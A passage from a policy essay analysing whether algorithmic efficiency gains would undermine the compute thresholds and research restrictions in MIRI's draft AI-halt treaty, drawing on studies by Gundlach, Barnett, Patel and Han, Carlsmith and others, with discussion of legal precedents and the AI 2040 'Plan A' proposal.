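| 16 H100s for a year, 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| MIRI's approval threshold, 10²² FLOP | 10.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The two laws impose duties on developers but don't ban training, so a dangerous model that falls below their thresholds escapes oversight that might not have stopped it.

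Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The table suggests a longer grace period. Even at the sixtyfold rate, MIRI's ban would fail within six months only if R were less than eight times T. That could be the case if today's models are already close to dangerous, which nobody can rule out, but Barnett's view then depends on an assumption about R as well as on the pace of research.

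### Lowering the threshold

The obvious reply is to lower the threshold regularly. If a treaty body lowers it by a factor of h each year, the formula becomes

life in years = log(R ÷ T) ÷ log(g ÷ h),

and the threshold never fails if h is at least as large as g. In principle this costs developers of general models nothing in capability, since they can train an equally good model each year with less compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for a pause, wants regulators to have the power to revise thresholds quickly.

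 That proposal points to the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission change the figure without full approval from the European Parliament.

A treaty between rivals would be harder to adjust. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the change. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, the two countries would have to agree to cut the threshold tenfold every year, and each cut would ban work that had been legal.

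Drafters could avoid the yearly vote by writing a schedule into the treaty, but they would have to guess g in advance. If they planned for a threefold fall each year and the true rate was tenfold, a gap of 1,000 would last 5.7 years, nearly twice as long as with a fixed threshold but still not decades. Monitored training runs would give the technical body some evidence of the true rate, though not of hidden progress.

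Regular cuts would also restrict harmless work, because some kinds of AI become efficient more slowly than others. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the compute needed for a standard image-recognition task halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or fell about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose an image model needs a hundredth of the legal limit today. If the limit fell tenfold a year to keep up with language models, training that image model would become illegal after a little over three years, even with efficiency improving at that rate. MIRI's draft would allow exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses that officials judge safe, but more projects would need them as the limit fell.

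The legal limit is still easier to lower than the limit on unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues accept that the cluster limit may have to fall as well, perhaps from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. Halving it offsets less than eight months of progress at the threefold annual rate and less than four months at the tenfold rate. Lowering it to a single H100 offsets two and a half years at threefold and 14 months at tenfold. They already expect a limit of 16 to be challenging to enforce. Below that, inspectors would be looking for individual chips and eventually home computers.

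Lowering thresholds could therefore work for a halt of a few years if progress is slow and the initial gap is large. It is a poor plan for a halt of several decades unless something else brings g close to one.

### Do leaders and defenders gain too?

Pilz and colleagues take a less alarming view of efficiency gains, which they say have two effects. The access effect lets more people train a model of a given quality as the cost falls. The performance effect lets everyone train a better model for the same money, including the companies that spend the most. Those companies therefore stay ahead and are likely to be the first to encounter a dangerous capability.

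This gives society some time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread. A leading developer could warn the government, or use its stronger model to find and fix security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If it does, governments can address the worst risks for a while by overseeing only the largest developers, even as a fixed threshold becomes less effective. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, for example in biotechnology, where attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model doesn't help the defender enough. Leaders also lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling.

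The argument works reasonably well for a law like the EU's, which lets the leaders continue, but it mostly fails under a halt, which holds them back. Today, a company that trains with 10²⁶ FLOP uses 200 times as much compute as someone could get from 16 H100s in a year. Under a legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the company could use only twice as much. Efficiency gains would still help lawful developers, at least where the rules allowed new methods, but would no longer keep them far ahead of a covert project.

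Defenders would have an advantage for a while because the draft would let people keep using models that existed before the halt. A covert project with 16 H100s would need about 4.8 years of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate, or 2.3 years at the tenfold rate, plus the year of training, to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. States could also authorise stronger models for defence, but a general model strong enough to be useful might be the kind of system the halt is meant to prevent.

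### A pause in which only computing grows

A pause could become harder to maintain even if algorithms stopped improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models, so the gap stays the same, but they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more of it for secret research and catches up sooner.

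A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts cheating after a year of compliance, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to detect cheating and respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring. In Gan's main example, after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile until at least month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worthwhile.

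Gan chose the values of cooperation and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took several other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is more plausible than any particular date. In the model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause only if the stock of computing keeps growing. MIRI's draft would allow chip production to continue under supervision, so on Gan's assumptions its inspectors would have to detect cheating faster each year, even if a research ban worked perfectly.

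## Would a cap on compute slow algorithmic research by itself?

If a cap on chips and training runs also slowed algorithmic research, states would have less need to restrict that research directly. Sastry and colleagues point out that researchers with more compute can test more ideas, so a cap could slow algorithmic progress by limiting experiments. It could also limit developers' gains from existing methods, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. The evidence suggests that a cap would remove much of the extra savings from larger runs, but that only a very tight cap would stop researchers from inventing new methods.

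### Savings that grow with scale

The best evidence that a cap would slow progress comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They tried to account for the roughly 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, changing one component of a model at a time to measure its contribution. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a 21.7-fold gain over the networks that preceded the Transformer, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as those networks, so the savings evidently overlap. Adding published estimates for methods they did not test, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

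They then checked whether the savings depend on scale. They trained small models of two designs, the Transformer and the LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard before it. For each design they took the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute and fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, 1.9 is the part of it that no amount of compute removes, C is training compute, and A and α are constants. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Suppose an LSTM trained with C FLOP and a Transformer trained with C′ FLOP reach the same loss. Then C′ is proportional to C^(0.067 ÷ 0.093), or C^0.72, and

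saving = C ÷ C′ ∝ C^0.28.

The saving roughly doubles with ten times as much compute, and it grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments. By contrast, a Transformer with its newer components reverted had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's, so those components save about the same proportion at any size.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow as fast as model size, a correction known as Chinchilla after the model they trained. The two recipes perform almost equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but their performance diverges above that.

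In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They estimate a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla and 2.6-fold from everything else. Multiplying the unrounded factors gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Transformers and Chinchilla account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply.

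These savings grow only if training runs grow. Suppose developers switch to Transformers and then invent nothing more, while their training runs grow about fourfold a year, as those of notable models have. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to the previous year's Transformer. If a treaty then caps the size of training runs, the Transformer keeps its advantage over the LSTM at that size, but the advantage stops growing.

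Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) applies this to MIRI's draft. If past rates of progress include gains that came from scale, a hard cap on training runs should last longer than those rates imply, and states have less need to ban research. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought estimates that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with about every seven months as budgets grew. The curves in Gundlach's latest version also imply that progress would have been roughly half as fast, with efficiency rising about 50-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The difference may be larger, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, reduce the compute needed by a factor of two at every scale. Forethought cites two studies that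 found sevenfold and twentyfold savings, both growing with scale.

The same reasoning counts against restricting research while letting training runs grow. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, so researchers would be unlikely to miss it for long. Forethought therefore doubts plans such as AI 2040, which would increase training runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

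However, MIRI's cap would not undo the gains already made. Its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is almost 80 times the scale in Gundlach's calculation. The cap would also not protect against another invention as important as the Transformer. The saving from such an invention would depend on how much compute the dangerous capability takes with existing methods, even if nobody may train at that scale. Suppose it takes 10²⁷ FLOP, and someone finds a design that improves on the Transformer as the Transformer improved on the LSTM. If Gundlach's curves held that far, the new design would cut the requirement about 8,500-fold, to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, well under the limit. Scale dependence therefore suggests that a cap would slow steady progress, but not that it would make such jumps smaller.

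### How far the curves can be trusted

The weak point of Gundlach's result is extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents become very large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they also varied the loss at that point, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. Transformers and Chinchilla still accounted for most of the gain in each case, so the estimate of their share, 88%, is more robust than the estimate of the total, 3,360-fold.

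The exponents might be wrong if the LSTMs were poorly tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training, which has since become a major source of gains. Epoch adds that AI capabilities improved over the year before its February 2026 overview without much growth in training compute. Savings that depend on growing scale can't easily explain that improvement.

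### The compute behind past inventions

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a cap would also hinder discovery, because a scale-dependent method may look unimpressive in a small test. To examine how much compute researchers had used, Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original publication and recorded the combined speed of the chips. When publications left out details, he asked some of the researchers.

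| Innovation | Year | Compute for reported experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters | 2017 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| ZeRO, which splits a model's memory across chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run a Transformer | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
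| FP8-LM, training with 8-bit numbers | 2023 | 1 × 10²³ | 16 |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | 2024 | 2 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ | Unknown |

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. About half needed no more than eight H100s, and about half needed no more than 10²¹ FLOP, slightly less than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. He therefore thinks only a very tight cap would slow progress dramatically.

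His data offer some support for the opposite view. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute, but most of those help developers spread training over many chips, so they are little use to someone with few. Excluding those nine, only nine of the remaining 27 used less than 10²¹ FLOP. The innovations that used little compute are also mostly old, and none of the eight from 2024 would have fit under a limit of 10²¹ FLOP. Hardware figures are missing for 13 entries, including ten of the twelve that took more than 10²² FLOP, so the result for eight H100s rests mainly on innovations that used less compute.

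The compute used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If both trends continue, the median innovation of 2028, excluding those that use negligible compute, will take around 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress. But part of the growth may reflect what researchers had available rather than what the work required. Muon, for instance, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, which uses eight H100s.

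This gives little reassurance about MIRI's draft, which sets far looser limits than 10²¹ FLOP. Every entry in the catalogue took less than 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²³ in a year. It could match the compute used for the Transformer in about 40 minutes and for Chinchilla in about two and a half months. Inspectors might also miss work of that size. The cluster would be unable to run only the methods that need hundreds of chips at once, and a small cluster has no use for most of those.

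The catalogue leaves out a great deal of compute. Publications rarely describe failed experiments, and researchers often use far more compute later to confirm that a method works in large models. Epoch quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Barnett's figures also exclude earlier work that each invention built on, secret methods at closed companies, and post-training. He calls them a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but the amount they needed could be lower than his figures, because people with less compute would run smaller tests and abandon failures sooner. They might also turn to methods suited to small training runs, which are the ones that would undermine a cap.

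Small experiments can reveal how a method scales, though not reliably. Gundlach and colleagues measured the different slopes of LSTMs and Transformers in three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. But Kaplan's recipe was wrong partly because his team fitted it to models that were too small, and Hoffmann's team needed about 10²³ FLOP to correct it. Researchers under a cap would probably make more such mistakes and take longer to find them.

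*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines a model of AI progress with OpenAI's forecasts of its own compute spending, which show growth slowing. It projects that even this slowdown would delay AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. A halt would restrict compute far more severely.

### Gains from data and stronger models

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data, as Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He makes some exceptions for recent work, including reinforcement learning and Muon. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using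 up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they gave a gain of about 1.6-fold a year.

Patel and Han warn that their models were too small to show the full benefit of some recipes. They also think careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If that is right, a cap would stop the growth in savings from methods like the Transformer but leave developers at the scale where good data helps most. Progress from better data is still limited, because most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same scrape of the web, and nobody can keep improving a fixed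 stock of text indefinitely.

Developers can add to the stock of training data by paying experts or by having a model write new text. When a stronger model writes the text, some of the gain comes from distillation. Distillation could continue under a halt, because the draft lets people keep using existing models, but it could only pass on capabilities that those models already have.

That distinction greatly affects how long a cap might last. If a new capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithmic progress cuts that requirement tenfold a year, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep the capability out of reach for three years. At the 2.1-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, it would do so for about nine years, and at Patel and Han's rate for about 15. Both slower rates are probably too low, because they leave out reinforcement learning, which has produced new capabilities without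 a stronger teacher. But the tenfold rate is probably too high for a capability that nobody has demonstrated.

### Byrnes's critique

Steve Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post he says he wrote quickly and as a non-expert. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows two- or threefold for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold for five other changes that Gundlach's team examined, and another twofold for tricks the team left out.

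Byrnes attributes the rest to other causes. Ho's faster rate, he argues, counts the growing advantage of the Transformer as though researchers had kept inventing things. Some improvements make chips run closer to their rated speed, but those have a ceiling because no chip can exceed 100%. As a check, he breaks down the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 with nanochat:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (efficient use of chips) × 8 (better data).

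The factors are guesses that he chose to fit the total. They show that his account is possible, but don't confirm it.

Commenters objected that Byrnes was leaving too much out. One listed more than a dozen methods in DeepSeek's models and in Kimi K2, another Chinese model, that Gundlach's team had not tested, and estimated that Muon alone halves the compute needed. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these methods fell outside the study, which was meant to explain an estimate that ends in 2023. Byrnes accepted the objection and raised his own figure, which had been three- to fivefold, to tenfold. The same commenter presented a chart on which DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes thought DeepMind's data could explain this, since Gopher's training collection included about 20 times as much text from books.

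Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning and similar methods are efficiency gains too, because they let a small model match a much larger one that lacks them. Byrnes agrees that such methods are important but puts them in a separate category. The commenter's definition is more useful for a treaty, because a threshold fails when the compute requirement falls below it, whatever the cause. With efficiency gains of 30% a year, a cap with a thousandfold margin would last about 26 years, but only if data and post-training stopped improving.

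### A state outside the agreement with few chips

A country that refused to join the coalition would face no legal cap, but might be unable to buy many chips. In a post about such countries, the MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that algorithmic progress there could eventually cancel the coalition's computing advantage. The team thinks this would take "many years of research by a compute-poor rogue state", but gives no calculation.

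The table gives a rough estimate for a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. It shows how many years of progress an outsider would need before it could train such a model in one further year. It uses Patel and Han's rate, Gundlach's rate and Epoch's best guess, and assumes the same chip performance as for the unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s.

| Outsider's chips | FLOP in a year | 1.6× a year | 2.1× a year | 10× a year |
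|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 × 10²³ | 17 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 H100s | 3 × 10²⁴ | 13 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

MIRI's estimate of "many years" is plausible for a country with a hundred chips and slow progress, but much too optimistic for a country with thousands. The coalition would therefore need to recruit or disarm anyone who already has a large stock of chips. MIRI proposes this, and adds that chips wear out and that an outsider could hardly replace them without the handful of companies that make the chips, memory and lithography machines.

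These rates come from research by the whole world, and one isolated country would probably progress more slowly. But it would start with all research published before the halt and any models it could download, so it could reach known capabilities sooner than new ones. Chips might not be its main constraint. Barnett infers from his catalogue that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have enough hardware for the experiments.

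Researchers would be harder to replace because, MIRI's team believes, relatively few people can advance frontier AI. The team thinks that even a handful moving abroad could give a project outside the agreement a disproportionate boost. Its draft agreement would therefore forbid people and organisations in member states to fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world.

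## Which research would be restricted, and could states restrict it?

Two articles of MIRI's draft agreement deal with research. Article VIII defines what the agreement restricts, and Article IX sets out how states must enforce it. The restrictions apply only to research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues list four kinds:

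1. better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed
2. distributed training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute thresholds
3. advances in manufacturing AI chips
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

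Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general cognitive capabilities. The restrictions could also extend to approaches other than machine learning, such as brain-inspired AI, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

### Who decides, and what states must do

The agreement's technical body would have a Research Controls division with a representative from every member state. The division would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled. States would have to prevent prohibited research, and to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. (The draft uses "restricted research" for both categories, while Scher's 2026 paper on verification uses it only for research that an agreement bans.) Article VIII gives no test for choosing between the categories,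 so the division would have a lot of discretion.

The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could change the definitions. An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, lets the head of the technical body change research rules, like compute thresholds, for thirty days in an emergency. A majority of a 15-member council could then keep the change in force. Under the November 2025 draft, either the United States or China could veto an extension, and an emergency ban on a new method would then lapse.

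Article IX requires each state to have a domestic agency keep in touch with researchers who work close to the boundary, penalise those who cross it, and run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. The core group is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of them presumably work near the boundary.

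The agency would have to share reports of accidental discoveries with the Research Controls division. Through this system, which is meant to contain dangerous discoveries, Chinese officials could therefore learn about one made in California.

The ban on assisting prohibited research abroad also covers projects split between countries. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three states would be responsible. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

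### Why the list includes distributed training and chips

Distributed training lets chips in different places train one model together while exchanging relatively little data. It could make large training runs much harder to find, though it doesn't in itself make a model more capable. Twenty unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, ten times the draft's limit, if they lost no efficiency by working apart.

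Training methods that need little communication between chips would also undermine one way of checking declared data centres. With the algorithms of 2025, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could limit connection speeds so that the chips could run existing models but not train new ones.

Similarly, an easier way to manufacture AI chips could allow companies other than the few that now make them to produce chips that nobody tracks. More efficient chip designs would let a covert data centre use less electricity, which would make it easier to hide.

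The case for restricting chip design is the weaker of the two. The draft measures clusters by their computing speed, so a faster chip would not increase the computing power that someone could legally keep unmonitored. A ban would also deprive people of cheaper computing for the AI models they are still allowed to use. In his 2026 paper, Scher lists chip design only as something an agreement might restrict.

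### Four cases near the boundary

The earlier version of the draft has a much broader definition, which covers any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would make them more capable or make AI more efficient. Those methods include model architectures, optimizers such as Muon, and ways of selecting or generating data. The definition excludes prompting because it doesn't change a model's parameters. The table applies both versions to four imagined discoveries.

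| Discovery | Earlier version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| An optimizer that halves training compute | Restricted | Depends on whether halving is "dramatic" |
| A better training dataset | Restricted if made for frontier models | Unclear whether a dataset counts as a training method |
| An interpretability finding that also improves training | Restricted if it improves frontier methods | Depends on the size of the improvement |
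| An efficiency gain for a narrow medical model | Restricted only if it also improves frontier methods | Permitted unless it advances general capabilities |

The November text gives no figure for a "dramatic" saving. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues are stricter than in their article, saying the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. The difference matters because small gains multiply. Five methods that each make training 1.5 times as efficient, none of them dramatic alone, together make it 7.6 times as efficient.

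The two versions also require different evidence. Under the earlier one, an inspector would only have to show that a researcher had improved an optimizer for frontier models. Under the November version, the inspector would have to estimate how much compute the improvement saves. A small test could miss a saving that appears only at large scale, and a larger test might itself break the agreement.

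Datasets are harder to classify because people often improve data for other reasons. A library might digitise its archive, or a publisher might correct its mathematics textbooks. A definition that includes data could therefore affect people who have nothing to do with AI. But excluding data may miss the larger source of progress, since better data saved more compute than better recipes did in Patel and Han's experiment. Inspectors could control the use of a dataset more easily than its creation, because developers would have to show them the data for any run above 10²² FLOP.

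Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. Suppose one of them is looking for signs of deception and finds that part of the network is redundant, and that a model without it trains just as well with half the compute. Neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research, so work that was legal when she began may have produced something she must report and can't publish. An inspector would have to establish what she understood and when in order to show that she broke the rules.

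The medical case is clear if the saving depends on something particular to medicine, such as how a scanner forms an image. It is less clear when the medical model is a Transformer, because the same method might also work in a language model. The obvious way to find out is to try it in a language model, which is the kind of experiment the agreement is supposed to prevent.

A definition based on subject, like the earlier one, restricts more harmless research than one based on effect, but it is easier to enforce because inspectors don't have to predict what a discovery will lead to. The draft's list of approved training methods partly avoids the need for such predictions, because inspectors only have to check whether a method is on the list, not how much it helps. But the list only works for training runs they know about. Scher's 2026 paper takes no position on where the boundary should be,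 even though the amount of research that inspectors must check depends on it.

### Restricting research under American law

The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covers the manufacture of atomic weapons and the production of fissionable material, unless the government decides publication would be safe. People call such information "born secret" because the rule applies from the moment of discovery, even to private researchers working without government help. The Act punishes unauthorised disclosure with fines and imprisonment. Scher and colleagues want the Research Controls division to manage the boundary between restricted and permitted research as US nuclear officials do. The nuclear officials have an easier job, because they can recognise details such as the critical mass of plutonium as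 sensitive, while the importance of a new training method may not be obvious even to its inventor.

The courts have never settled whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They came closest in *United States v. Progressive* in 1979, when a magazine planned to publish an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal trial judge temporarily blocked the article. While the magazine was appealing, others published similar information, and the government dropped the case as moot. The order is weak authority because no higher court ruled on it. It also failed to keep the information secret, because other people already knew enough to publish it.

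The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is narrower. It lets government agencies impose secrecy orders on patent applications that affect national security. An order can forbid the inventor to disclose or even use the invention. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. But the Act covers only inventions that somebody tries to patent, so an AI company could avoid it by keeping a training method as a trade secret.

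Cryptography also produced the main cases on computer code. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. However, it said judges should consider what the code does as well as what it expresses, which gives the government more room to regulate it.

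These cases suggest that a ban on publishing training code would be legally risky, but they don't settle the question. Both concerned licences to share code rather than a ban on experiments, and the Supreme Court did not hear either case.

In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Alex Mark examines proposals to license AI models and to classify AI research as secret. Scher supervised the work, which MIRI describes on its website as a starting point. Mark concludes that the First Amendment may give algorithms and model outputs some protection but doesn't rule out regulation. An agency would need legal authority for its rules, and courts could review them. The government would also have to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models, because it can't take such an interest away without fair procedures.

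A criminal law that relied on the draft's flexible terms, such as "significantly" and "dramatically", would invite the objection that researchers can't tell what is illegal, especially if an international body could change the boundary at short notice. The government would face less legal risk if it withdrew public funding, as it did in 2014 for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But private companies pay for most frontier AI research, so this would restrict much less of it.

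### What the restrictions would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice some benefits of more capable AI, but say people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones. They also hope the research ban would do little damage outside AI. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, broadly supports restraint in AI development but suspects that specialised AI would replace fewer of the lost benefits than its advocates hope.

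Carlsmith also estimates roughly how much a year's delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Suppose safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks. Another year's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether the aim is to protect humanity's whole future or people alive today. He thinks this is easy to achieve for several years but perhaps not for decades. This is a problem for the case for a research ban, because a cap on compute might be enough for a short halt, and the ban is most necessary in the later years, when the case for further delay is weakest.

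Another drawback is that researchers might avoid useful safety work if they feared it would lead to a banned result. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of a pause is to allow time for safety research on real AI systems, including research that AI does itself. MIRI's draft also depends on such research, since one suggested condition for ending the halt is a strong safety field with a years-long record of success. Researchers could ask the Research Controls division whether a project is legal, and the earlier version of the draft encourages states to fund safety work. But no official can predict what a project will discover, so some researchers would probably still avoid this work.

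Enforcement would also require governments to watch researchers. The November draft suggests interviewing them and monitoring their employment, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* adds monitoring their whereabouts. Scher and colleagues want the methods to be non-invasive, and propose narrow powers under multilateral control. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear publications, though this doesn't show that extending such powers would be wise. Carlsmith considers the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithmic research much more frightening than monitoring chips.

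A government could abuse these powers against its political opponents. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a reasonable argument for a halt, but it doesn't show that the halt should include a research ban. To show that, they would have to compare their agreement with one that limits only chips and training. Such an agreement would give governments less power over researchers, though it might not last as long.

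Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a committed government could enforce a ban within its own borders. Governments already prohibit some research on chemical and biological weapons, and a serious threat of punishment would deter most people. But he doubts that a country could be confident that a rival had no secret programme. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a covert project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He expects that a halt would slow algorithmic progress, and thinks that controls on compute could prevent disaster for at least a few years. He considers the difficulty of restricting algorithms a serious and potentially fatal barrier to a pause of several decades.

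### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach to research. The scenario, also called Plan A, recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group believes people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would gain control of the hardware by tracing an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and moving them to licensed data centres, where each side could inspect the other's work.

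Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes an arrangement in which the public could see almost anything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model parameters and customer data would remain secret. If either of the two countries objected to a piece of research, their governments would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

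This makes the definition problem easier. If someone invented a new optimizer, American and Chinese researchers could both test it and argue from the same evidence about whether to allow it. Governments would not have to anticipate every case in the treaty, and outsiders could point out breaches of a loosely worded rule. The post's author works at METR, which recently assessed the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance by its connection to that risk, and for months only a small group at METR could see all the answers. With open research, they could have followed up on anything that looked suspicious.

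The author admits that openness would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China, and expects governments to settle for third-party audits. Companies might also sue. According to an article in Lawfare, US courts have sometimes protected trade secrets from the government, but have given little guidance on which disclosure rules would go too far.

A more serious objection is that open research helps covert projects. In the discussion thread *AI 2040 Plan A*, one critic argues that only vetted people should have access to AI research, and that passing it on should be a serious crime. The critic accepts that this would slow research drastically, but regards the slowdown as most of the benefit. The untraced chips make the concern more pressing. At 1.5% of the total, they would number 15,000 for every million H100s in the world. A project with all 15,000 could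 perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at the performance MIRI assumes for small clusters, and it could use every published improvement.

Carlsmith also argues that before rivals let each other train a stronger model, each will want proof that the model is safe, and that this proof may reveal how to build it. Sharing research freely removes this obstacle but speeds up any secret project, which shortens the time a pause can last. Plan A can accept more of this risk than MIRI's proposal can, because it aims for a ten-year delay rather than an indefinite halt. It would still need a way to detect hidden work, since a state could publish most of its research and keep the best results secret.

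## Does AI research leave a physical trace?

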